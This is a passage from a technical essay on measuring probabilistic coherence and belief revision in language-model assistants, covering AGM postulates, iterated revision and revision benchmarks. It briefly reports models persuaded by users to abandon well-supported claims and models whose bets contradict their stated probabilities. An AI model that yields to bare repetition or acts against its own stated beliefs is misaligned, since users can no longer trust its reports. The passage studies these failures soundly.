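| Model | Mean violation | Mean commitment score | Coverage | Correct when committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 0.115 | 7.4% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 0.674 | 30.9% | 51% |
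| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 1.164 | 41.7% | 57% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 1.698 | 79.4% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest violation score, but it committed itself on only about 15 of the 204 items. TinyLlama violated coherence on every item, because it tended to answer "yes" to both questions.

The violation score is zero whenever the probabilities of an answer and its negation add up to 1 or less, so a model that gives 0.05 to everything gets a perfect score without doing any logic. But a model can also avoid violations while committing fully, by giving 1 to the right answer and 0 to its negation.

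Abstaining is correct on 62 of the items, where neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the premises and an ideal model would say "no" to both questions. But Qwen2.5-3B did not abstain selectively. It committed to an answer on 6% of the items where the conclusion follows, 8% of those where its negation follows, and 3% of those where neither follows.

Coverage guards against this better than the commitment score does. A model that answers 0.5 to both questions has a commitment score of 1, the same as the ideal model on a settled item, but it has not taken a position. The violation score also depends on the questions being about entailment. If the questions were about whether each statement is true, probabilities summing to 0.1 would be badly incoherent, because a buyer could pay 0.10 for two bets that together return 1.

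Mohammad and Hasan's figures need some caution. They report that 6.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's items had a violation and that the largest was 0.245, which would put the mean below 0.016, not at 0.025. The main models also have only about 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had to answer in one word without reasoning. In a further run, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a coverage of 40%. These percentages are no guide to current frontier models, which are much larger and usually reason before answering, but the arithmetic applies to a model of any size.

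### Consistency checks on forecasters

We can check whether a model's forecast about 2028 is consistent with its other forecasts before we know whether it is correct. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, generated groups of related questions, asked models each question separately, and scored the answers by arbitrage, meaning the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies if the forecasts were treated as prices.

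Their imaginary trader moves the model's probability for an event from p to q. The trader gains log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The score is the largest total gain the trader can guarantee. For a statement and its negation it is

−2 log[ √(p(A)(1 − p(¬A))) + √((1 − p(A))p(¬A)) ].

The assistant's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 score about 0.043. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.21 also exceed 1 by 0.2 in total, but they score about 0.145 because the logarithm penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score roughly that much.

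The table shows five of their ten checks on questions from prediction websites. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The last column gives the correlation, across the tested models, between incoherence on the check and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts.

| Check | What coherence requires | Failures | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
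| Paraphrase | equal probabilities for equivalent questions | 56% | 0.57 |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) within the limits set by p(A) and p(B) | 24% | 0.68 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) is the average of p(A given B) and p(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 47% | 0.20 |

On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was still 0.71 for the conditional check but −0.36 for the negation check. Any such correlation arises partly because better models do better at both tasks.

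Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with nearby ones that satisfied a particular check. This reduced violations of that check but did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks. They also note that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question. This resembles Qwen2.5-3B's abstention, except that the forecaster's probabilities add up to exactly 1.

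Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models with their measure, which covers every logical relation among the chosen events at once. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping ranges for a stock's next daily return. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the range that combines them, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. The arbitrage takes three bets, so the profit per unit staked is about 0.011. Mean profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

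That correlation holds between models and does not make coherence a test of accuracy. A forecaster that is certain of a single wrong outcome is perfectly coherent. Good calibration does not guarantee coherence either. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In an example from Kato, a forecaster always gives the right answer, 0 or 1, when asked about an event that happens half the time, but always gives 0.5 when asked about its negation. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the probabilities of the event and its negation never add up to 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, even where their confidence appeared well calibrated.

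### Updating and acting on probabilities

Probabilities can also fail to fit together over time. Suppose the assistant gives a Friday migration a probability of 0.6. It thinks that the backup system would report a delay with a probability of 0.2 if the migration is going to be on Friday, and 0.8 otherwise. When the system does report a delay, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

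An assistant that now said 0.5 would be incoherent, although 0.5 is a perfectly good probability by itself.

A bettor can exploit this kind of incoherence with bets placed before and after the news. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's current probabilities with the average it expects after updating. If the difference is D, the bettor is certain to win up to D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. For example, if the assistant gives M1 a probability of 0.7 now but expects to give it 0.5 on average after the next report, D is 0.2 and the bettor can take up to a sixth of its wealth. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses another test, predictive resampling, which checks for drift as a model conditions on its own outputs.

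Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested how models update their probabilities, using records of patients who might have diabetes. They compared the probability a model stated after receiving new information with the probability Bayes' rule gives from the model's other answers. Across seven models, the mean squared difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, where 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of about 50 percentage points.

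They also checked whether models bet according to their beliefs. Each model gave probabilities for 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A separate prompt gave it the market's odds and told it to bet up to $100. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet on the event. No model's bets were consistent with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models' bets were often consistent less than half the time. Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain this, since six of the seven models always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin.

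The market's odds are evidence, but they don't justify the models' change of mind, because moving part of the way towards the market's probability never changes which side is the better bet. It is more plausible that the two prompts elicited different estimates. The models' bets were stable, with a correlation of about 90% between the directions they chose under two different betting goals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that, conversely, an agent's beliefs can guide its actions without forming a coherent probability distribution.

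In tests by Pal and colleagues, better-calibrated models followed Bayes' rule more closely (a rank correlation of 0.96), but they did not consistently bet more in line with their beliefs (correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25).

Newer models update much better when they can reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models all the probabilities they needed to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments. Without reasoning, the models' answers soon moved far from the correct ones, but newer models that reasoned first were nearly exact in the simple version. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to write and run code.

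Filbry and colleagues also found that coherence depends on whether the answers share a context. When they asked related forecasting questions in separate chats, they could make Dutch books in more than half the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule tested. When they asked within one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar removed almost all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by asking for all 14 probabilities at once. These results are encouraging for commitments within one interaction, but the questions came close together, not hundreds of turns apart.

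### When joint inconsistency is reasonable

Two paradoxes suggest that some jointly inconsistent commitments are reasonable. One is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, which came up in the case for attenuation (the postulate that larger minimal conflicts score lower). The other is David Makinson's preface paradox, in which an author stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains errors.

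An assistant can easily end up in the author's position. Suppose it writes a report of 500 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 500 are true is under 1% (0.99^500). If the assistant adds "at least one of these statements is false", the report becomes inconsistent, even though the new statement has a probability of about 99.3%. Deleting just one statement would restore consistency, but deleting the warning removes the most probable statement, and deleting one of the others at random will probably remove a true one.

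Both paradoxes rely on the Lockean thesis, that it is rational to believe a statement if its probability reaches some threshold above 1/2. All the statements in a set can reach the threshold together only if the set's score on Knight's measure is at least that high. M4 and M5 score 1/2, so they cannot both reach any permitted threshold. M1, M2 and M3 could all reach 0.6 but not 0.9, whereas the ten server claims could all reach 0.9 but no higher. This also supports attenuation, although a high score shows only that the commitments could be reasonable, not that the assistant has good evidence for them.

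Kyburg himself responded by giving up the rule that someone who accepts each of several statements must also accept their conjunction. The assistant may then stand by each statement in the report without claiming that they are all true. However, a user can no longer combine accepted statements freely, which planning requires.

One can also keep the rule and restrict which beliefs count. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove when the beliefs that reach a probability threshold include everything that follows from them. There must be a strongest accepted statement, and each situation in which it is true must be more probable than all the situations in which it is false combined. Suppose the migration has a 50% chance of happening on Friday, 30% on Saturday, 15% on Sunday and 5% of not happening. At a threshold of 0.8,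 the assistant can accept "Friday or Saturday" and everything that follows from it, because even Saturday's 30% exceeds the remaining 20%.

In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, this condition lets people accept only certainties, so nobody may accept that a particular ticket will lose. That blocks the paradox, but the condition is sensitive to irrelevant detail. Suppose the report is equally likely to be in French or Welsh, whatever the migration date. Dividing each situation by language then gives two Saturday situations with a probability of 15% each. Both are below 20%, so the beliefs at the same threshold are no longer closed.

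A different reply separates belief from assertion. Someone who holds a lottery ticket may be confident that it will lose but should say only that it will probably lose. An assistant could likewise commit to "M1 has a 90% chance of being true" instead of M1. Such commitments are consistent as long as the probabilities are coherent, but they don't determine how likely a plan is to work. If a plan depends on three claims with a 90% chance each, the chance that all three are true is anywhere from 70% to 90%. With ten such claims the range is 0% to 90%, so the assistant has to estimate the chance of the whole plan separately.

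## Rules for changing commitments

The measures so far can be used to grade a store's current state, but not to determine how the store should change when new information arrives. Suppose the migration assistant's store contains only M2 (if the migration is on Friday, the backup is finished by Thursday), M3 (the backup is not finished by Thursday) and M6 (the report will be in French). These statements are consistent until the client confirms that the migration is on Friday (M1). To accept M1 and stay consistent, the assistant has to give up M2 or M3, but it has no reason to give up M6.

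The standard theory of such changes is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had studied how belief change relates to "if" sentences.

### Three operations and eight postulates

AGM represents a person's commitments as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows from it. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from the statements in X. The theory has three operations:

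- Expansion, written K + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where ∪ joins two sets.
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes enough statements that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, written K ∗ p, accepts p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent.

The Levi identity, after Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two:

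K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The assistant first withdraws any commitment to the negation of the new statement, then adds the statement. With a belief base, it can also reverse the order, for example by accepting the Friday date and then looking for something to withdraw. This order is probably more common in conversation. It does not work with a belief set, because the contradiction would make the set include every sentence in the language before the assistant could remove anything.

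AGM lays down eight postulates for revision. In the table, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result contains the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new statement together. |
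| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, none of them go. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Accepting a consistent statement never leaves a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new statement makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond learning p and then adding q. |
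| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing that the two steps would keep. |

The last two together mean that it should not matter whether two compatible pieces of news arrive in one message or in two.

Inclusion limits what an assistant may add only when the new information is compatible with its beliefs. If the new statement p contradicts the beliefs K, then K + p contains every statement, so any result satisfies the postulate. Inclusion also never stops the assistant from dropping beliefs. *AGM-Bench*, a benchmark that tests language models against the postulates, describes inclusion as "minimal change", which is a much broader idea.

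"Preservation" also has more than one meaning. In *RG FormEp Session 1*, a set of teaching notes, it means that learning something compatible with one's beliefs is no reason to drop any of them, which is part of vacuity. *AGM-Bench* lists vacuity separately and uses "preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay unchanged. When the client confirms the Friday date, the first sense does not apply, because M1 contradicts the store, but the second requires keeping M6.

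Even vacuity is open to dispute. The notes describe someone who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. He learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so he no longer knows whether those two are Italian or French, but he still believes that Satie is French. He then learns that all three are compatriots. This is compatible with his belief about Satie, so vacuity requires him to keep that belief and conclude that all three are French. Many people would be unsure whether all three are French or Italian.

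### A worked revision

M2 and M3 together entail that the migration is not on Friday (¬f). To accept M1, the assistant has to weaken the store until ¬f no longer follows. The largest parts of the store that do not entail ¬f, which theorists call remainders, are {M2, M6} and {M3, M6}.

AGM's main construction is partial meet contraction. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the assistant keeps only the statements that all the selected remainders share. The table shows the possible results for this store.

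| Remainders selected | Store after adding M1 | What it implies about the backup |
|---|---|---|
| both (full meet) | M1, M6 | nothing |
| {M2, M6} | M1, M2, M6 | finished by Thursday |
| {M3, M6} | M1, M3, M6 | not finished by Thursday |

With only two remainders, the assistant either picks one or keeps what both have in common. With more than two, it can also select some of them and keep what those have in common. If the assistant had also said that a Friday migration requires the new servers to be live by Thursday (M7) and that they will not be live by then (M8), there would be four remainders, each containing M6, one of M2 and M3, and one of M7 and M8. An assistant that trusts M3 more than M2 but cannot choose between M7 and M8 would select the two remainders that contain M3. It would keep M3 and M6, which both remainders contain, and drop M2, M7 and M8.

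M6 is kept every time because the store is an explicit list and M6 is not used to derive ¬f. A belief set, however, can lose M6. If it contains ¬f, it also contains "the migration is not on Friday, or the report will not be in French", which entails ¬f when combined with M6. Some remainders therefore keep this derived statement and leave out M6, so full meet contraction removes M6.

Jin and Thielscher (2006) point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that when new information contradicts a belief set, full meet revision keeps only the new information and what follows from it. This "amnesic" revision still satisfies all eight AGM postulates for revision. They quote the philosopher Hans Rott, who calls it "a pure myth" that AGM rests on a principle of minimal change. An assistant could therefore satisfy the postulates even if it discarded all its earlier commitments after every contradiction.

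For belief bases, Sven Ove Hansson's relevance postulate prevents such losses. If the assistant drops another statement q while giving up p, there must be a set of its old statements, including all those it kept, that does not entail p but would if q were added. Dropping M6 to give up ¬f violates this postulate, because M6 never helps to derive ¬f.

### Choosing by entrenchment

The postulates permit every row of the table above. Aravanis (2025) explains in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that the postulates determine which revisions are acceptable, and that choosing one requires information that logic does not supply.

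Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment and giving up the least entrenched first. He thought entrenchment should reflect how useful a belief is in inquiry, and that laws of nature should usually outrank single facts. M2 is a general requirement and M3 a single fact, so this guideline favours keeping M2 and concluding that the backup will be finished by Thursday. That conclusion is dangerous if M3 is an hour-old report from the backup system, because a belief can be useful without being probable.

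In an entrenchment ranking, a statement also can't be more entrenched than something it entails, since giving up the consequence means giving up the statement too. Together with Gärdenfors's other conditions, this implies that "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q. When the assistant gives up p, it keeps q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

The sentence ¬f is equivalent to the conjunction of "¬f or b", which is M2 in another form, and "¬f or ¬b". Suppose M2 is more entrenched than ¬f. Then "¬f or ¬b" must be exactly as entrenched as ¬f, because a conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. The assistant therefore keeps M2 and gives up M3. Under this rule it keeps M6 only if "¬f or d" is more entrenched than ¬f, whereas with the belief base it keeps M6 whatever the ranking.

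According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contraction by entrenchment is equivalent to partial meet contraction in which a transitive preference selects the remainders. Revisions built this way satisfy all eight postulates.

Obtaining the ranking is harder. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on obtaining preferences from users, data or experts. A commitment store that records who said what can help, because the developer can then rank commitments by source. The developer could place the client's confirmed dates above tool reports, tool reports above the assistant's own inferences, and those inferences above guesses. The developer has to fix this ranking before scoring anything, because almost any withdrawal can look reasonable under a ranking invented afterwards.

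### Recovery

AGM has separate postulates for contraction, and the most debated of them is recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If someone gives up p and then accepts it again, all the original beliefs come back. This seems right for a person who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. Belief sets behave this way because a set that contains q also contains "if p then q". Partial meet contraction by p always keeps that conditional, so adding p back restores q.

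The Stanford Encyclopedia gives counterexamples to recovery. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, and she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then says that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was a novel.

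In another example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal, then gives up both beliefs. When they learn that George is a shoplifter, they have to accept again that he is a criminal. Recovery then requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Belief bases avoid this. Suppose the assistant's list contains "the migration is on Friday" and "the migration is on Friday at 6 pm". If it gives up the Friday date, it must remove both statements. If it later learns that the migration is on Friday after all, it adds back only the date, and the time remains unknown.

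Removing recovery from belief sets has proved difficult. A postulate called core-retainment looks weaker, since it only requires each lost belief to have contributed in some way to p, but for belief sets it implies recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal avoids recovery, but it has the odd side effect that, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well. If an assistant using severe withdrawal could give up the Friday date and keep the French report, it could not give up the report and keep the date.

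The pocket and Cleopatra cases differ in whether the original reasons for the lost beliefs still hold. If a user writes "sorry, ignore my last message, it is Friday after all", the assistant should restore the plans it had dropped, unless it dropped them because they came from another project's calendar. Someone testing a model therefore needs to check why it gave up statements before counting a failure to recover them as an error.

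### Leaving unrelated commitments alone

Because the eight postulates permit amnesic revision, Rohit Parikh proposed a further condition in 1999. If a belief set splits into two parts that share no simple statements (atoms), and the new information concerns only one part, the other part should stay the same. In symbols, if K = Cn(x, y), x and y share no atoms, and p uses only atoms from x, then K ∗ p and K contain exactly the same statements outside the vocabulary of x.

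Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, prove that any set of formulas has a finest division into parts with no atoms in common. They also recount Parikh's finding that partial meet revision can violate his condition. Full meet revision of a belief set violates it when a message about the migration date causes the loss of the French report.

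For belief sets, the condition can also be too strict. M2, M3 and M6 have the same consequences as the separate statements ¬f, ¬b and d. In the finest division of the belief set, the migration date, the backup and the report are therefore unrelated. When the assistant learns f, it may then change only its beliefs about the date. It has to keep M3 and give up M2, however well established M2 is, because the connection M2 makes between the migration and the backup is no longer visible after closure.

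Grouping the explicit statements by the atoms they share avoids this. M2 and M3 both contain b, so they belong together, and M6 is separate. Sharing atoms is only a rough guide to relatedness, however. "Client data stays in the EU" and "the backup server is in Virginia" may share no atoms after extraction, but they are related because Virginia is outside the EU. If such background knowledge matters, it has to be in the store as its own statement.

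### Repeated revision

The AGM postulates constrain only one revision at a time, so a sequence of revisions can be unreasonable even if each one is acceptable. Suppose the migration can happen only on Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and the assistant ranks the dates in that order, from most to least plausible. It therefore believes the migration is on Friday. It then learns that the date is not Friday and changes to Saturday. When it next learns that the date is Sunday or Monday, it should choose Sunday, as it would have if it had learned this first. But AGM lets it reorder the remaining dates for no reason after ruling out Friday, so it may choose Monday.

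*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) adds four postulates to rule out such sequences. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, a formalisation of that paper, has a counterexample for each postulate, which shows that none of the four follows from the others. The example about dates is based on one of these counterexamples.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q entails p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A more specific message makes the earlier, vaguer one redundant. |
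| DP2 | If q entails ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A message that contradicts the previous one cancels it. |
| DP3 | If K ∗ q entails p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q entails p | If learning q alone would lead to p, learning p first must not prevent this. |
| DP4 | If K ∗ q does not entail ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q does not entail ¬p | If learning q alone would not rule out p, learning p first must not change this. |

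The choice of Monday violates DP1. In these postulates, K has to stand for a belief state, which includes both the beliefs and a ranking of possible situations. Two assistants may both believe the date is Friday but disagree about the next most likely date. Darwiche and Pearl first stated the postulates for belief sets alone, and in that form one of the four conflicted with AGM.

DP2 is the most disputed. Jin and Thielscher discuss a counterexample by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, in which someone learns in one message that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and later learns that the adder does not. Because the later message contradicts the earlier one, DP2 cancels the entire earlier message, including the information about the multiplier. Jin and Thielscher defend DP2 by arguing that learning p gives no reason to reorder the situations in which p is false. Developers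 can avoid this result by splitting messages at "and", since news about the adder does not contradict a separate statement about the multiplier.

The four postulates also permit too much forgetting. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, notices that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is not a bird. They should still believe that it is red. But under Craig Boutilier's natural revision, which satisfies all four postulates, they stop believing this.

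The same thing can happen to the migration assistant. Suppose it starts with no opinion, then learns that the migration is on Friday, and then that the report will be in French. The table ranks each situation by how implausible it is after both messages, with 0 for what the assistant believes. Natural revision gives rank 0 only to the most plausible situations that fit the latest message. Jin and Thielscher's own method, reinforcement revision, raises the rank of every situation that conflicts with a message, by 1 in this example.

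| Situation | Natural revision | Reinforcement revision |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, French | 0 | 0 |
| Friday, not French | 1 | 1 |
| not Friday, French | 2 | 1 |
| not Friday, not French | 2 | 2 |

If the assistant now learns that the migration is not on Friday, it moves to the lowest-ranked situations that remain. Under natural revision, two situations tie for lowest, so it no longer has a view about the report's language. Under reinforcement revision, it still believes that the report will be in French.

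Jin and Thielscher add a postulate called independence, which requires that (K ∗ p) ∗ ¬q entail p whenever K ∗ ¬q does not entail ¬p. An assistant that learns p and later rejects q must therefore keep p, unless it thought before learning p that p would be false if q were false.

Reinforcement revision increases support for a statement each time it is received. Jin and Thielscher consider this suitable when reports come from independent sources. An assistant using this method would need to recognise when a user is repeating a claim, because those repetitions are not independent.

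Parikh's condition and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates cannot both hold in every case. Suppose the assistant believes that the migration is on Friday and that the report will be in French. It receives a message that the migration is not on Friday and the report will be in French, then a second message that the report will not be in French. Under Parikh's condition, the second message does not affect its belief about the migration date, so it should still believe that the migration is not on Friday. But the second message contradicts the first, so DP2 requires the same result as if only the second had arrived. In that case, Parikh's condition would preserve the original belief that the migration is on Friday.

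*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) proves that each of the four postulates conflicts with Parikh's condition in this way. Where they conflict, Parikh's condition seems the better choice for long interactions, because a user who corrects one detail of a message rarely means to cancel the rest.

### Rejecting new information

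AGM assumes that new information is more reliable than old beliefs. In conversation, the new information is often just the user's latest message. If a user says the migration is on Friday, then Monday, then Friday again, an assistant that satisfies the success postulate agrees every time. Such an assistant is easily swayed, like the models that Sokol and colleagues persuaded to abandon well-established propositions without specific counterevidence. A high success rate in a test is therefore good only if the model should have accepted the new information.

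One way to keep the success postulate is to change the input from the user's claim to a report of that claim. The assistant accepts "the user says that the migration is on Monday", which is true whether or not the user is right, and then decides separately whether to believe that the migration is on Monday. This matches how the store treats quotations, but the assistant still needs a rule for deciding when to believe the user.

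Non-prioritised revision supplies such rules by letting the assistant reject what it learns. The simplest form is credibility-limited revision. The developer specifies a set C of credible statements, and the assistant revises normally if p is in C and changes nothing otherwise. Success gives way to relative success, which *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes as requiring that either nothing happens or the assistant accepts the statement. Other forms differ in what they protect and how much they accept:

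- In Makinson's screened revision, certain core beliefs are immune. The assistant accepts only statements that are consistent with the core, and never gives up a core belief to make room for them.
- In semi-revision, the assistant adds the new statement and then restores consistency by removing either that statement or some of the old ones.
- In selective revision, it may accept part of a message. If a user says that the migration and the audit have both moved to Monday, the assistant might accept the new migration date and query the other.

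One of the usual conditions on credibility-limited revision causes problems in conversation. It requires that an assistant willing to accept a statement also be willing to accept anything weaker. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) describe someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, and doesn't believe it until they learn that the King visited a local school. The claim and its explanation together are stronger than the claim alone, yet easier to believe. Booth and Varzinczak therefore develop forms of revision that drop this condition.

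An assistant should probably do the same. If a user says that a backup that normally takes three days finished in four minutes, the assistant can reasonably ask for an explanation. If the user adds that only a few files had changed, the assistant should accept the claim.

Relative success has the opposite weakness to success, because an assistant can fully satisfy it by rejecting every correction. A test therefore needs messages that the assistant should accept and messages that it should reject, scored separately. For example, the assistant should accept a verified report from the backup system and reject a bare assertion that 2 + 2 = 5.

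### Rates of excess and missed retraction

AGM normally starts from a consistent belief set and does not measure how inconsistent a store is. A different operation, consolidation, restores consistency to a belief base without new information.

The postulates can still serve as tests. The violation rate for each postulate is the fraction of applicable trials in which the model breaks it. Vacuity applies only when the new information is compatible with the old, and inclusion can be violated only in the same cases. Testing extensionality requires pairs of conversations that differ only in wording. Testing DP1 and DP2 requires one conversation in which the model learns p and then q, and another in which it learns only q. Models can answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the tester should also repeat identical conversations to find out how many apparent violations are noise.

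Test designers also have to separate news about a fixed situation from news that the situation has changed. Theorists call revising beliefs in response to the second kind of news "updating". Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of two servers is running. If it learns that server A was running, it should conclude that server B was not, but if it learns that someone has just started server A, it should not draw that conclusion. A test that expected the same answer in both cases would mark correct reasoning as an error.

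Violation rates alone are not enough, because the assistant that wipes its store has none on the eight AGM postulates. It is more informative to compare the statements a model withdraws with those it needed to withdraw. Let A be the explicit commitments in force before the model accepts p, and let W be those it then withdraws. Let N be a minimal set of statements whose removal makes the rest of A compatible with p, so that putting any member of N back would restore the conflict. Using # for the number of members and \ for "without", the two rates are:

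excess retraction = #(W \ N) / #(A \ N)

missed retraction = #(N \ W) / #N

Excess retraction is the share of statements the model withdrew among those it could have kept. Missed retraction is the share of statements the model kept among those it had to withdraw. If several sets N are possible and no ranking decides between them, the tester uses the one with the fewest missed retractions and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest excess retractions. The table shows both rates when the store contains M2, M3 and M6 and the model accepts M1.

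| Statements withdrawn | Excess retraction | Missed retraction |
|---|---|---|
| M2 or M3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| none | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| M2 and M3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| M6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| M2, M3 and M6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

A model can bring one rate to zero by withdrawing everything and the other by withdrawing nothing, so the tester must report both. Over many trials, the tester adds up the numerators and the denominators separately. If p is compatible with the store, N is empty and the trial counts only towards excess retraction.

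Full meet revision of the belief base withdraws both M2 and M3, which is defensible when the assistant has no reason to prefer either. The tester can report these losses separately from the loss of M6, a loss that no partial meet revision of the base allows. Alternatively, the test can supply a ranking of M2 and M3. If the conversation establishes that M3 is a verified report and M2 was a guess, N is {M2}, and a model that withdraws M3 instead has one excess retraction and one missed retraction.

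To find W, the tester has to ask about every earlier commitment after the new information arrives, because models often abandon statements without any notice in their output. A model that now answers "I'm not sure" about the language of the report has withdrawn M6. Trials in which the model rejects p belong in the separate acceptance scores, because a justified rejection requires no withdrawals.

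Finding N exactly can be slow for large stores. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in general, so, as with SAT, no known method is fast in every case. Test designers can avoid the problem by building small stores with known conflicts. *DeltaLogic* similarly takes existing logic problems, changes a premise slightly and asks whether the earlier conclusion should stand. The nearest published counterparts to the two rates are in *AGM-Bench*, which calls the withdrawal of beliefs unaffected by the new evidence "collateral damage" and the retention of retracted information "belief inertia".

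Both rates depend on logical conflict, so they miss commitments that have lost their support without being contradicted. If the assistant booked engineers for Friday because of the migration, and the migration then moves to Monday, "the engineers are coming on Friday" is still consistent with everything else. Catching these missed retractions requires a store that records the reason for each statement, as truth maintenance systems do. N can then also include statements whose only recorded reason no longer holds.

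## How language models revise when tested

Language models both withdraw statements they could have kept and keep statements they should have withdrawn. Which mistake is more common depends on the model, the subject and how the tester announces the change, so results from one test often do not carry over to another.

### An early test of updating and holding firm

One of the first tests was Belief-R, which Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues introduced in *Belief Revision* (2024). It adapts a psychology experiment that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. A model first reads that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises:

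- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

Most people take an open library to be a further requirement, so the correct answer in the dataset becomes "she may or may not study late". Textbooks are only another reason to study, so the original conclusion still holds.

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. Most of the smaller ones almost never gave the new answer when they should have. Larger models updated more often, but those that did well on the updating cases tended to do badly when the conclusion should stand. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged about 50% across the two kinds of case.

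A model that never revised its conclusions would also average 50%, although by classical logic all its answers would be correct. The premise about the library contradicts nothing, so the vacuity postulate requires the model to keep its conclusion, and the question in the prompt is what "necessarily" follows. Wilie and colleagues took their correct answers from a majority of five annotators and kept only the questions on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the total. Belief-R therefore measures whether a model reads conditionals the way most people do, and a low score does not show that the model revises irrationally. Reading conditionals this way is still useful for an assistant. If an engineer says "if the backup server has enough space, the backup is finished by Thursday", the assistant should probably stop treating M2 as a guarantee.

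### Testing against the postulates

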